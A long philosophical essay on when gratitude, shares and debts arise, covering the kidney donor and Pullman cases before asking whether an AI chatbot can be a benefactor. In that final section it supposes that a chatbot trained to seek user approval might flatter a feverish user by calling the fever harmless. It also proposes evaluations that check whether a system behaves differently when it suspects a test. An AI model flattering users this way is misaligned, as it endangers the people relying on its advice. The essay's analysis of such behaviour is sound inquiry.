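When hunters in Alaska bring a whale ashore, people can have a claim to a share because they owned the equipment, did some of the work, or live in the community. Under the rules that Widlok describes, the owner of the harpoon, the captain and the harpooner each get a particular part. The other crew members get equal shares, whether they turned out for a few days or the whole season. About a third of the whale goes to feasts at which everybody in the community receives something. None of these people has to thank the captain for his generosity when he hands over their meat, because it wasn't his to keep.

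Common ownership is the simplest ground for claiming a share. If two sisters inherit a house and one collects the rent, half of it already belongs to the other, so sending it to her isn't a gift. Mauss's ground is past contribution, which gives a claim only to people who have contributed. Membership gives everyone in the group a claim, but someone has to decide who belongs and why members should have a claim on this particular good. Citizenship gives a South African a plausible claim on the country's minerals, which no one made, but a much weaker claim on a neighbour's bicycle. Anyone who wants the public to share in the wealth AI produces will also need to choose among these grounds.

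People disagree about what entitles someone to a share, even in small communities. Li (2025), in *Theorizing ethnographically*, found that Indigenous highlanders in Sulawesi in the 1990s based ownership on a person's labour. Belonging to the same family or village gave people little claim to each other's food or work. This counts against the common idea that Indigenous people naturally share everything, and suggests that a claim based on membership has to be argued for, or at least be customary.

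Li also holds that there can be no sharing unless others acknowledge the claimant as an owner. In Kalimantan, where she did research with Pujo Semedi, plantation companies had occupied villagers' land to grow oil palms. The villagers were sure they owned a share of the wealth, but the companies and their allies in government saw no grounds for paying them. Without acknowledgement, as Li says, they got no share, but they may still have been right that one was due. If they were, a company that built them a school and invited them to a ceremony of thanks would be asking for gratitude for a small part of what it owed them.

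### How secure a share is

Demand sharing may work only where people live close together. Widlok says it depends on ties that people can treat as kinship, ways of talking that let them demand and complain without starting a fight, and physical presence. A person who sits down near a hearth is already making a claim, whereas someone who stays away is much less likely to get anything. Widlok thinks sharing breaks down when people move into closed-off homes and begin to treat kinship as a fixed list of members. Bird-David similarly stresses that Nayaka who wanted something could see what others had and ask for it on the spot.

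Sharing can extend beyond small groups, but only if institutions replace the pressure that people exert face to face. A modern citizen can't nag the finance minister for a share the way people in a camp nag each other. She needs courts, elections and published accounts instead, and these are harder to use. But she can get a pension even if her neighbours dislike her. The hungry woman who got nothing from her neighbours' pot might have preferred a monthly payment that didn't depend on how well she hinted.

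Calling a payment a share implies that withholding it would be wrong, but whoever distributes it may still be able to withhold it. Widlok suggests that taxation can be a form of sharing, since it lets poorer citizens use collective wealth, but warns that the body that collects and distributes the money may abuse its control. He also describes how Australian governments tried to organise welfare payments so that Aboriginal recipients couldn't share them "too much". The money may have been due to the recipients, but officials still had views about how they should use it.

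People can also use the idea of a share to belittle real generosity. If the man who received the kidney told his colleague that he was only taking his share, he would be wrong, and she would have good reason to be hurt. The !Kung insults are different because the hunter knows the custom and joins in. The insults deny him rank, but he can still see how much everybody enjoys the meat.

People can be generous even in handing over a real share. A captain who goes back through rough seas to bring an elderly widow her piece of the whale is giving her what is hers, but he takes more trouble than he has to. She can be grateful for the trouble without owing him anything for the whale. Whether something is a gift or a share determines whether the receiver has anything to repay, but if Segal is right that we sometimes owe gratitude for what was already due to us, it doesn't determine whether the receiver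 should be grateful.

### Passing a benefit on

A donated kidney is not a share, so a recipient who can't repay the giver needs another way to respond. One popular suggestion is that he should do good to someone else. Benjamin Franklin proposed this in a 1784 letter to Benjamin Webb, who was short of money. Franklin sent him ten gold coins but said that he was only lending them. Webb was to repay him by lending the sum to another honest man in distress, on the same terms, and Franklin hoped that it would pass through many hands before it reached a "knave" who kept it.

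How far the money goes depends on how many people are knaves. If each borrower passes it on with probability *p*, it helps an average of 1 + *p* + *p*² + … = 1/(1 − *p*) people, including Webb. That is ten people if nine borrowers in ten are honest, and two if only half are.

Franklin kept the language of debt, which suits a fixed sum of money but not a kidney. A recipient who thinks he owes strangers a kidney's worth of good has as little hope of repaying them as of repaying his donor, and because there are far more of them, he might end up feeling indebted to everyone on the waiting list. It also isn't clear that helping others gives anything back to the donor. Franklin wanted his money passed on, but the donor may have wanted only her colleague to live. It is better to say that gratitude can make someone notice people who need what he once needed. If he volunteers on a dialysis ward, that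 doesn't repay the donor, and he should still drive her to hospital when she asks.

Experiments suggest that people who receive help sometimes help others in turn, though not reliably. In one of Bartlett and DeSteno's 2006 experiments, people whom someone had just helped were more willing to do a favour for a stranger, but the effect faded when the researchers made them aware of what had caused their feeling. This looks more like the effect of a good mood than a considered response to a benefit, and another of their findings later failed to replicate, which is a reason for caution. *The Social Contagion of Generosity* (Tsvetkova and Macy, 2014) found in an online experiment that receiving help could make people more generous to others, while watching other people help could make them less generous, perhaps because their own help then seemed unnecessary.

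People may pass on unkindness more readily than kindness. *Paying It Forward* (Gray, Ward and Norton, 2014) describes five experiments in which an anonymous person split money or work with participants greedily, equally or generously. Each participant then made a split with someone new. People who had received an equal split tended to pass on an equal one, but greed carried over more strongly than generosity did.

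All these experiments involved small favours or sums, which participants could pass on soon afterwards. Someone who has been given years of life has much longer to respond, perhaps in ways that no experimenter would count, such as agreeing to donate his own organs when he dies. But he also has more time to forget, and we can't tell from the experiments whether responding or forgetting is more common.

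## Whether a great benefit gives the giver authority

A man whose colleague gave him one of her kidneys decides for himself to respond by volunteering on a dialysis ward. According to the fifth step of the argument from debt to deference, she should have some say in that decision, because whoever stands below another person owes that person deference. Deference can mean courtesy, such as letting someone speak first, but concluding that her wishes must guide him requires something closer to obedience. She must have authority over him, meaning a right to give him instructions that he has a duty to follow because she gave them.

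Lower rank doesn't by itself create a duty to obey. The second-best chess player in the world needn't do what the champion tells him. A soldier must obey his captain, but that duty comes from the captain's office. If a private drags his captain out of a burning lorry, the captain owes him his life but still has authority over him. A defender of the fifth step therefore needs to show that a great benefit is itself a source of authority.

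### What the laws of Athens claimed

The best-known argument that a great benefit gives the giver authority is in Plato's *Crito*. Socrates is in prison awaiting execution, and his friend Crito wants to help him escape. Socrates imagines what the laws of Athens would say to him (50a–51c). They would say that he owes them his birth, since his father married his mother under them, and his upbringing, since they told his father to educate him in music and gymnastics. They would conclude that he is their child and slave, and no more their equal than a son is his father's. On their view, a son may not hit his father back, and a citizen owes his country even more reverence than he owes his parents. If it orders him to prison or to war, he must either persuade it that the order is unjust or obey.

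Much of this argument depends on comparing the city to a parent, but grown children don't owe their parents lifelong obedience, whatever else they owe them for their upbringing. The comparison with a slave is worse, since masters held slaves by force, whether or not they had ever done them any good. The laws have two better arguments. They say that Socrates agreed to obey by staying in Athens for seventy years when he could have left with his property, and that a city can't last if private citizens ignore its verdicts. Neither argument depends on gratitude, so both would apply equally to a citizen for whom Athens had done very little.

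The American philosopher A. John Simmons made an influential case against basing political obligation on gratitude in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979). He held that we owe gratitude only if the giver voluntarily made some special effort or sacrifice for suitable reasons. States seldom meet these conditions. A taxpayer helps to fund a stranger's schooling because the law makes her, and she gets roads and schools in return. Simmons also doubted that an institution can have the motives that call for gratitude.

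A defender could reply that voters sometimes choose to pay for other people's children out of goodwill. But Simmons also objected that even when a receiver owes gratitude, the giver isn't entitled to decide what form it takes. This objection applies to private givers too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions his example of a Good Samaritan who damages her car while rushing someone to hospital. The patient should perhaps offer to pay for the repair, but he doesn't have to vote as she tells him, even if she would much rather have his vote than the money.

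Givers may have a limited say over what they gave. The philosopher Paul Camenisch argued that a receiver should respect certain "use conditions", so that someone who accepts a rare edition of Kant and throws it away has been ungrateful. The man with the kidney should take his tablets for the same reason. This is the closest a giver comes to authority, but it doesn't extend beyond the gift to the rest of the receiver's life. It also gives little support to the argument made by the laws of Athens. A city that teaches a boy to read can reasonably hope that he won't burn down its library, but it can't expect him never to write against the city.

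### Acting against a giver's interests

A. D. M. Walker tried to rescue the political argument in 1988. He argued that someone who has received a benefit should not act against the giver's interests. Since every citizen has received benefits from the state, and breaking the law is against the state's interests, he concluded that every citizen has an obligation of gratitude to obey the law. Walker thought citizens owe this obligation to their fellow citizens as a group, which partly answers Simmons's doubt about institutions.

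Walker's starting point is plausible and fits some evidence about how people behave. The Liu Chao Lab, a psychology laboratory at Beijing Normal University, suggests in a summary that grateful people do fewer things that might harm a giver's interests, such as punishing the giver. The lab calls this a potential dark side of gratitude, presumably because some givers deserve punishment.

George Klosko replied to Walker that the obligation is too weak to support a general duty to obey. Most acts of disobedience do the state almost no harm. If a driver runs a red light on an empty road, the government is no worse off, so gratitude gives her hardly any reason to stop. Where disobedience would do serious damage, there is usually a stronger reason against it than gratitude, such as the danger to other people. A defender could say that citizens have received so much that even slight harm to the state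 is wrong. But the man with the kidney owes his life to his colleague, and it still isn't wrong for him to apply for a job that she wants.

Another problem with using Walker's principle to support the fifth step is that the principle protects the giver's interests, whereas authority concerns her commands, and the two can conflict. If the donor has been drinking and asks her colleague for her car keys, gratitude is a reason to refuse. A citizen who breaks an unjust law to get it changed may likewise serve the state's interests better than one who obeys.

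Cases are harder when a just complaint would harm the giver. Suppose the donor now runs the department and tells six people, including the man who received her kidney, to each leave five hours of overtime a week off their timesheets. Over a fifty-week year, they will lose pay for 1,500 hours, including 250 of his. If he reports her, she may lose her job.

He could give up his own 250 hours as a favour to her, but he doesn't have to. The other 1,250 hours belong to people who owe her nothing, and he can't give up their wages to show his gratitude. So he should report her if nothing else will stop her. Gratitude still affects how he does it. He ought to speak to her privately first and give her a chance to correct the records. If two ways of getting people paid would work equally well, he should choose the one that harms her less, and he should take no pleasure in her disgrace. If she replies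 that he of all people should keep quiet, she is asking for his silence in return for the kidney.

### The kind master

Even a receiver who knows that he owes no obedience may have good reason to behave as though he did. The philosopher Philip Pettit explains why in *Republicanism* (1997) with the case of a slave whose kind master never beats him, feeds him well and lets him do more or less as he likes. Pettit rejects a common view of freedom, that people are free to the extent that nobody interferes with them. He thinks the slave is dominated, and therefore unfree, even if the master never interferes, because the slave enjoys this treatment only as long as the master wishes. The master could change his mind, or die and leave the slave to a cruel son, so the slave has to watch the master's moods and be careful what he says.

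Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reply that the common view can explain what is wrong here. The slave can speak his mind or keep his master's favour, but probably not both, and that is a loss of freedom in the ordinary sense. They and Pettit disagree most clearly about a master who would certainly never punish anything. Few people who receive a benefit can be that certain of the giver, so on either view they usually have reason to worry.

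Unlike a slaveholder, a giver may have no power to hurt the receiver except by ceasing to help him, and people aren't normally dominated by everyone who might decline to give them things. In *Exchange and Power in Social Life* (1964), the sociologist Peter Blau described when help does produce power. If someone needs a service but can't offer anything in return, find it elsewhere, take it by force or learn to do without it, he has to comply with what the provider wants.

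An unrepayable benefit rules out the first of these options, at least when the giver has no use for anything the receiver could offer. Such a giver can also threaten to stop more easily, because she would lose nothing by stopping unless she cares what happens to him. A baker who refuses to serve a customer, by contrast, loses the customer's money. Even if the giver never demands thanks or mentions stopping, a receiver who knows she could stop may start to agree with her.

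The giver's power over the recipient depends less on the size of the benefit than on what would happen without it. Suppose the donor pays $1,200 a month towards her colleague's rent. If she stopped, he could move to a smaller flat further out, which he would mind about as much as losing $300 a month. He has reason to put up with demands that bother him less than that loss would, and to refuse the rest. If there were no other flat, she would have much more power over him for the same $1,200. The donated kidney gives her no such power, because she can't take it back.

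A more serious case comes from Pullman, the town that the railway-carriage manufacturer George Pullman built for his workers near Chicago in the 1880s. The town had good houses, parks and a library, and Pullman was both employer and landlord. In the depression that began in 1893, his company cut wages but not rents. A committee of workers complained in May 1894, and the company soon laid off three of the committee's members. The other workers then went on strike. The company denied that it was retaliating, but the workers had little reason to wait to find out, because the same man could take away both their wages and their homes.

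The social reformer Jane Addams compared Pullman to King Lear in her essay "A Modern Lear". She thought both men had been generous, expected gratitude and could not understand why the people they had helped wanted to decide things for themselves. The comparison makes Pullman look a little more generous than he was, since he charged rent and expected the town to make a profit. But the parks were a real benefit, and a worker could be glad of them and still want a say in his wages.

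### Whether saying thanks quiets protest

Dependence can make people afraid to complain, and gratitude might make them less willing to complain even without any threat. Richard Eibach, Matthew Wilmot and Lisa Libby argued in 2015 that norms of gratitude encourage people to defend the social system they live under. In their account, people learn that it is rude to criticise someone who has just helped them, then extend this rule to governments and other institutions, and feel that a citizen who has received benefits ought not to complain. Their article reviewed existing research and did not test the idea.

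Ksenofontov and Becker (2019), in *The Harmful Side of Thanks*, tested a related idea in five studies with 825 people. In each study, someone with more power treated the participants unfairly and then did them a favour. In the first, a manager in a computer game kept all the easy tasks for himself, so that only he could earn lottery tickets, and then promised the participant easier tasks. In the next two, students imagined a professor who marked them down for following his own advice, denied having given it, and then raised the mark slightly. The table gives effect sizes as differences measured in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores vary.

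| Participants | Powerful person | Who said thanks | Average protest with thanks | Average protest without | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 people in Germany | Unfair manager in a game | A group chosen at random | 3.89 | 4.35 | 0.42 |
| 125 students | Imagined professor | 42 who chose to | 3.78 | 4.22 | 0.39 |
| 264 students | Imagined professor | 64 who chose to | 3.62 | 4.03 | 0.41 |
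| 248 American women | Imagined sexist colleague | A group chosen at random | 4.20 | 4.24 | Close to zero |
| 93 women students | Sexist male student in a laboratory | 35 who chose to | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.74 |

The first four rows show people's willingness to protest. The last row shows the share of seven possible protests, such as filing a complaint, that they actually made. Effects of about 0.4 are modest. If scores follow a bell curve and we randomly pair students who said thanks with students who did not, the student who said thanks will be less willing to protest in about 61 of every 100 pairs.

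It is less clear that thanking caused the difference. Students who chose to thank the professor may have been more easygoing and would not have protested anyway. Only two of the studies assigned thanks at random. One found an effect that barely reached statistical significance. The other found none, although women who imagined thanking the colleague forgave him slightly more. Ksenofontov and Becker suggest that the colleague's behaviour was too unfair for thanks to make much difference, but they thought of this explanation after seeing the result.

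The last study is better evidence than it might seem. The male student had proposed a quota for men on the grounds that men won all the Nobel prizes, and then gave his course credits to "the ladies" because he didn't need them. The researchers let 61 of the women reply and gave 32 no chance to. If thanks only revealed who was easy-going, the women who couldn't reply should have protested less than those who chose not to thank him, because some of them would have been easy-going too. The two groups protested about equally. Because the groups were small, this only suggests that thanking him itself reduced protest. The difference between women who thanked him and the others remained a week later, with an effect size of 0.61.

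Morinaga, Ideguchi and colleagues (2021), in *The harmful side of expressing thanks*, repeated the professor scenario in Japan and added one about a boss. Thanks had no significant effect on protest or forgiveness in either scenario. But the analysed samples, 26 students in the first and 45 in the second, were too small to detect a modest effect reliably. Morinaga and colleagues also suggest that the thanks may have sounded unnatural, since Japanese students often thank a superior with an apology.

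In four experiments with 623 people, the psychologist Tong and his colleagues found that participants who had been led to feel grateful were more obedient when told to grind worms. Happiness and admiration did not have this effect. *Gratitude and Self-Benefiting Obedience* (2025) reports two more studies, in which gratitude seemed to encourage cheating by making people more obedient.

Tong's grateful participants obeyed people who had done nothing for them as well as people who had helped them. That counts against using the result to support the fifth step, because if gratitude made people recognize a giver's authority over them, they should obey the giver in particular. Tong's team found signs that gratitude increases obedience by making people want social harmony. Tong also warns against using the findings to explain atrocities.

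Gratitude in general doesn't seem to make people passive. *Glad to Help Out*, by Lee, Brodie and colleagues, analysed surveys of 207,919 adults in 22 countries and found that more grateful people were more likely to donate, volunteer and help strangers. Those activities rarely offend anyone powerful, but three further experiments, with 644 people, also asked about attending protests, contacting officials and speaking up when it was uncomfortable. Making people feel grateful neither raised nor lowered their willingness to do such things, though people who felt more grateful were somewhat more willing. The participants recalled any occasion for gratitude or watched a film about their university, rather than thanking someone who had just wronged them, so the results are compatible with Ksenofontov and Becker's.

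### Gratitude demanded of refugees and colonised peoples

When refugees complain, they often hear that they should be grateful. Ksenofontov and Becker mention a German minister who in 2015 called refugees ungrateful because they had left shelters where conditions were unbearable. The refugees may well have been grateful to Germany for letting them in, but their gratitude would not make the shelters any better or give them a reason to stay there.

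Mimi Thi Nguyen's *The Gift of Freedom* (2012) examines how the United States came to present its war in Vietnam and its admission of Vietnamese refugees as gifts of freedom. Nguyen argues that this gift creates a debt refugees can never fully repay. It marks them as people who once lacked freedom and who must keep proving that they now deserve it. She also discusses Phan Thi Kim Phuc, the girl in the 1972 photograph running, burned and naked, from a napalm attack. In 1996 Kim Phuc spoke of forgiveness at the Vietnam Veterans Memorial in Washington. Nguyen examines what such forgiveness does for a country that would like to regard the war as over and its intentions as good.

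Nguyen's argument doesn't show that refugees are wrong to be grateful. A church that housed a family for a year truly benefited them, and the family can be grateful to its members for life. They can also hold the government responsible for its part in the war that drove them from home. People who demand gratitude from refugees fail to separate the two, so thanking the church sounds like approving of the war.

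Colonial governments also justified their rule by its benefits. In December 1898 President McKinley described American rule over the Philippines as "benevolent assimilation", although many Filipinos had been fighting for independence and soon went to war with the United States. The colonial government went on to build schools and roads, but Filipinos had not been free to refuse that government. Frantz Fanon argued in *The Wretched of the Earth* (1961) that people in former colonies should regard aid from the European states that had ruled them as reparation and feel no special gratitude. Malcolm X made a similar point about civil rights in 1964, when he asked how you can thank a man "for giving you what's already yours".

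Help can also keep people dependent when nobody demands thanks. *A wolf in sheep's clothing?* distinguishes help that leaves the receiver reliant on the helper from help that lets him manage alone. In studies of 960 people in Germany and Israel, participants favoured giving refugees help that kept them reliant more when they felt threatened by refugees but also believed that society expected them to help. These findings are mostly correlations and concern what people said they would do, but they suggest that pressure to be generous doesn't guarantee help that makes the receivers more independent.

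### How a grateful person can complain

Gratitude and criticism are compatible because they usually concern different acts. A patient can be grateful to the surgeon who saved her and angry that the hospital sent her home too early. She can say both without first working out whether the hospital has done her more good than harm. Even Plato's laws, which demand so much of a citizen, allow him to try to persuade them. Socrates thought his criticism was one of the best things Athens had ever received.

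Whether she will complain depends partly on who controls her next appointment. If the surgeon decides whether to treat her again and what happens to her complaint, she would be wise to send only the thank-you card. She can safely send a complaint as well if somebody else investigates it, the surgeon can't refuse to treat her out of annoyance, and she could go to another hospital. The workers at Pullman lacked this protection, and better manners on either side would not have given it to them.

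The wording of thanks can also help. A student can acknowledge the favour without giving up her complaint by telling the professor "Thank you for raising our mark" rather than "Thank you for being so fair". She can add in the same message that she still disputes the original mark. No experiment described here tried this, but it would make it harder for either of them to treat the thanks as forgiveness.

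The man who received the kidney can do something similar when he reports the missing overtime. He can tell his colleague that he will always be grateful for what she did, that he would still drive her to hospital tomorrow, and that he is going to give the payroll office the true figures. She may never speak to him again, and he will have reason to be sorry about losing a friend, but she had no authority to require his silence.

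## Whether an AI can be a benefactor

The kidney donor did her colleague a great deal of good, whatever she asks of him at the office. Suppose that years later he develops a slight fever and describes it to a chatbot. It replies that people on anti-rejection drugs fight infections badly, and that he should go to hospital that night. He goes, and the doctors save both him and the kidney. The chatbot may have done as much for him as his colleague did, and he has no idea how he could repay it. But he may have benefited from the advice as people benefit from fine weather, without having a benefactor. If so, he can be very glad of the advice, but he has no reason to be grateful to the chatbot.

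### Agency and intention

Chatbots run on large language models, which developers train to predict text and then to give answers that people rate highly. Some of these systems can also carry out long tasks and change their plan when a step fails. This makes them agents in the thin sense that a chess program is an agent, but gratitude seems to need more than this. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, say it is generally agreed that AI systems aren't moral agents and can't be morally accountable. If the chatbot had told the man to sleep it off, he would probably have blamed the company or himself. Anyone who thinks it makes no sense to blame a program should find it hard to explain why it makes sense to thank one.

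Hunt holds that gratitude is fitting overall only towards agents, but he takes no position on whether disputed cases, such as governments and corporations, are agents. His view therefore leaves room for gratitude to an AI. He also thinks that emotions aimed at the wrong kind of object often feel "murky". A frail father who envies an oak tree its sturdy boughs can't really say what would have to be true for his envy to be fitting. Gratitude to a chatbot isn't murky, because someone who feels it can easily say that it would be fitting if the program meant to help him. If he is wrong about that, he has made a mistake of fact, which is harder to notice than a confused thought about a tree.

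Bardsley (2013), in *Mother Nature and the Mother of All Virtues*, argues that gratitude doesn't require an intention to help. In her view, gratitude can be appropriate toward any source of a valuable, unearned benefit, provided the benefit doesn't come from an accidental or regrettable feature of the source's character. We don't feel grateful to a stranger who drops $20 in the street, because there is nothing to celebrate in losing money. But we are grateful for a friend's small kindnesses even if he does them without thinking. Bardsley also discusses Christabel Bielenberg, who went to a Nazi headquarters to plead for her husband's life and saw a prisoner bear ill-treatment with calm courtesy. She felt "humbly grateful" to him, although he may not have known she was there. People found by rescue dogs are often grateful to the dogs, even though the dogs are probably trying to please their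 handlers.

The chatbot does well on this test. Its advice was valuable, the man had not earned it (unless he pays for the service), and the developers had worked hard to make it give such advice reliably. But a smoke alarm would pass too, which Bardsley might accept, since her purpose is to defend gratitude to ecosystems. Her more persuasive examples, however, all involve minds. Bielenberg admired the prisoner because it must have been very hard for him to stay calm. If he had felt nothing, there would have been much less to admire. So even someone who accepts Bardsley's view has reason to ask what, if anything, the chatbot thinks or feels.

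An agent can also pursue a goal that merely coincides with somebody's good. If training has made the chatbot aim at users' approval, it will usually give sound medical advice, because most users want that. But if the man had made it clear that he hoped to stay in bed, a chatbot with that aim might have told him the fever was nothing to worry about.

### Goodwill and cost

Earp and colleagues deny that AI systems help users for the users' own sake. How helpful the systems are depends on how providers choose to program them, and providers may regard users mainly as customers. When the makers of Replika, an AI companion, updated it so that it no longer returned sexual advances, some users said the change had harmed them.

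This dependence on a provider is a weaker objection than it looks. A woman's kindness also depends on other people, such as the parents who brought her up, and a head injury could end it, but that doesn't mean she was never kind. Earp and colleagues allow that a nurse who would stop washing patients if the hospital stopped paying her can still come to care about some of them. The more important question is whether the man's health itself affects how the chatbot works, apart from what he approves of or will pay for.

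Whether an AI can have goodwill also depends on whether goodwill requires feeling. If it does, a system that feels nothing can't have any, and Earp and colleagues stipulate that present systems aren't sentient. If goodwill requires only that someone's good reliably counts as a reason to help them, a system without feelings might have it. Most of us would hesitate to call this disposition goodwill in a person who lacked the feeling, because we have never met anyone who had the disposition without it.

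The donor risked her life for her colleague, whereas the chatbot presumably gave up nothing to answer his question, and its provider paid for the electricity. Hunt counts the giver's sacrifice among the less important grounds for gratitude, so the lack of one doesn't by itself rule out gratitude to a chatbot. But a sacrifice is also evidence of goodwill. Few people would undergo surgery for a colleague without caring about him, so the man had strong evidence that the donor cared. Patiently answering questions at three in the morning is also evidence of a nurse's goodwill, but not of a program's, because the program never gets tired. People who judge a chatbot by the signs they rely on with each other will therefore tend to overestimate its goodwill.

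### A system trained to serve

Seneca held that a slave who goes beyond his orders out of affection confers a benefit, because he gives something he could have withheld. His argument answers one objection to AI benefactors, that a system can only perform services if it belongs to a company and follows instructions, since the slave was also owned and under orders.

But developers shape whatever desires a chatbot has, whereas a Roman master did not create his slaves' desires. The two slaves at Grumentum had already deserted, so when they went back to save their mistress, they showed what they themselves wanted. If a chatbot adds a warning about the man's tablets that he didn't ask for, it does more than he requested but probably not more than it was trained to do, since its training may have rewarded such warnings. Chatbots do refuse some requests, but the provider has usually set the limits,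 so a refusal isn't good evidence that the chatbot could have withheld its help from him.

Seneca's remarks about the sun and moon suggest a reply. He thought that a good man helps all the more willingly because he cannot want otherwise. The philosopher Scott Davison holds that our gratitude disappears when we learn that a giver acted from an irresistible compulsion. Bardsley suggests that this may be because we don't want to celebrate compulsions, rather than because the giver had no choice. On Seneca's view or Bardsley's, a disposition that came from training could still support gratitude if it were good and belonged to the system.

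Because a company can retrain an AI next week, it is harder to say what "belonging to the system" means. But if an employer could rewrite a kind man's character overnight, we would still thank the man for what he did today. Training therefore doesn't rule out an AI benefactor any more than ownership does. The slaves Seneca praised, however, acted out of affection, and his argument gives no reason to think that a chatbot has any. If it did, its users might also have to ask whether they were wronging it. Seneca avoided that question about slaves when he praised them without objecting to slavery.

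### What would count as evidence

A chatbot's own statements are poor evidence of whether it has goodwill. Its developers trained it on a great deal of text in which people say they care about each other, and may then have trained it further to sound warm or to deny having feelings. It could therefore say that it cares about someone, or that it doesn't, regardless of which is true.

Researchers could learn more from cases where the user's good conflicts with other things that training might have rewarded. They could test whether a system gives unwelcome news to people who plainly want flattery, or advises a user to cancel his subscription when he would be better off without it. The tests would need to include situations unlike those in training and give no sign that anyone was checking. A system that passed them all would have something like goodwill, in the sense that doesn't require feeling.

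Evidence from inside the model would also help. Suppose researchers found one pattern of activity that tracked whether the user would approve of an answer and another that tracked whether the answer would do him good. They could alter each separately and see whether the advice changed. If only the first made a difference, the system would resemble a salesman who is honest because it helps him sell. If the second made a difference, the man would have better reason to think that his recovery mattered to what the chatbot said.

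Neither method would show that a system feels anything, because there is no agreed theory of which physical systems have experiences. A person who thinks goodwill requires feeling should remain unsure for longer than someone who does not. For now, the man who sincerely thanks the chatbot is making a guess about it. If the guess is wrong, it does him no harm unless he acts on it to his disadvantage.

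### Other people who helped

Whatever the chatbot is, many people contributed to its answer. Some of the engineers who built it presumably hoped it would help people like him, and that hope still counts even though they were paid. He may have reason to be grateful to them, as a swimmer may be grateful to someone who freely chose to become a lifeguard. It is less clear that he owes the company gratitude. Bardsley describes A. D. M. Walker's view that people can be grateful to a hospital or university because its policies and purposes are something like intentions. But a company that sells answers is closer to a shop. Bardsley says buying a sweater creates no obligation of gratitude, although the customer might be grateful for a salesperson's exceptional kindness. By the same reasoning, the man might be grateful if the company had checked its medical answers far more carefully than selling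 them required.

Other people helped without meaning to. *A Maussian bargain*, Fourcade and Kluttz's study of gifts in the digital economy, points out that people improve AI systems when they tag photographs, correct translations or pick out objects to prove that they are human. Employees who answer customers' questions may be producing the conversations that will train their replacements. They did not set out to benefit the man with the fever, so on the stricter view he owes them no gratitude. They may have a claim to better pay or a say in how the company uses their work. If they do, the company has to meet that claim, and a user's thanks wouldn't satisfy it.

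The people whose writing the model learned from are better candidates for gratitude. Suppose a woman with a transplanted kidney spent her evenings answering strangers' questions on an internet forum, and the model learned about fevers partly from her answers. She wanted to help anyone with a new kidney and a worrying temperature. The man is such a person, and her help reached him, though by a route she could not have imagined. She had goodwill and gave up her evenings, so he has a better reason to be grateful to her than to the chatbot. He will never learn her name, and her sentences mattered only in combination with thousands of others, but people are often grateful to strangers they can't identify.

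A novelist whose books helped the model write clear English had no such intention. On Hunt's view, the man can be glad that she wrote them, while Bardsley could allow him to be grateful to her, as Bielenberg was to the prisoner. Neither view settles whether the company was entitled to use the books. If it should have asked or paid, it took something that the novelist did not give.

### Discoveries made by AI

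The contributors to a scientific discovery can be easier to trace. Suppose a company announces that its model helped discover a new enzyme. A laboratory then replies that it had studied the enzyme for years and described its findings to the model.

The laboratory has a fair complaint if the model's contribution relied on what the scientists had shared, because they then made part of the discovery and should get credit for it. Otherwise, another team overtook them, which is painful but common in science. Records of what the scientists shared and when, and of what information the model had when it contributed, would be better evidence than either side's impression. Even if the model did rely on the findings, the scientists did not necessarily give them to the company as a gift. A scientist who describes unpublished work to a chatbot normally wants help with it. Thanking her for her generosity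 would then be the wrong response, because she would be asking for credit that was already hers.

OpenAI has faced a real complaint of this kind. In September 2026 it announced a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which carries a million-dollar prize. According to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the problem, alleged that the company had accessed their data and used their ideas. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports a milder claim, that the model may have drawn on one academic's unpublished work. OpenAI denies the allegations.

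On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. It had given the model roughly 4,000 problems during an internal evaluation, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The manuscripts fall into 372 groups of related results. Many have not been independently checked, though a computer program has verified some of the proofs. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

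Even if this model is an agent, it is a poor candidate for a giver, because it could solve the problems it was set without aiming to benefit any mathematician. OpenAI decided to publish the results, so if anybody conferred a benefit, the company did. It says it wants to enable further progress in mathematics. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which accompanied an earlier release, OpenAI said it wanted to "empower" scientists and was giving 100,000 of them free access to its best ChatGPT models. It will also pay for workshops on major AI-produced results, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Information Age notes that a reputation for brilliant mathematics could also help the company's planned stock market launch, but such mixed motives don't rule out gratitude.

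It is less certain that mathematicians received much of a benefit. Information Age reports that OpenAI retracted or amended several papers within days, and that one senior academic found the solution to a favourite problem so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. More than two dozen Fields Medal winners had already warned in an open letter that the rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematics. If that purpose is for people to understand why something is true, a correct proof that nobody can follow does little to serve it. Someone has to make the proofs readable and find the errors, and mathematicians who do this will also improve OpenAI's product and reputation.

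Some mathematicians saw the release as a claim to rank. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice*, a group called the Association for Human Mathematics described the publication of more than 700 files at once as a display of power rather than of learning, and asked researchers to stop working with the company. This is somewhat like the way Kwakiutl chiefs competed for rank by giving, except that mathematicians have not agreed to compete with OpenAI at producing manuscripts. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson better described what many of them may feel. He imagined someone who has spent his life learning to survive in a rainforest and suddenly finds a huge resort right beside him, so that the skills he still has no longer set him apart.

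### How people respond to helpful machines

People returned favours to computers long before chatbots could hold a conversation. In an experiment that B. J. Fogg and Clifford Nass reported in 1997, a computer helped people with one task, and then either the same computer or a different one asked them for help with the tedious job of comparing colours. People did more of this work for the computer that had helped them. Neither computer could have had any goodwill, and few participants would have said that it did.

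Yen-Ping Chang and colleagues studied gratitude toward computers, AI programs and nature in five online experiments with more than 2,000 participants, published in the journal *Emotion* in May 2026. According to The University Network's *Why We Feel Grateful Toward AI and Nature*, some participants read a passage that treated computers as having minds and perhaps free will, while others read a neutral description. The first group was more likely to see computers as responsive partners, and reported more gratitude, more trust and a stronger wish to protect them. Similar passages about AI programs, the Amazon rainforest and the Kuroshio Current in the Pacific had comparable effects. In another experiment, participants played a game with an AI program and felt more grateful when it helped them win more often.

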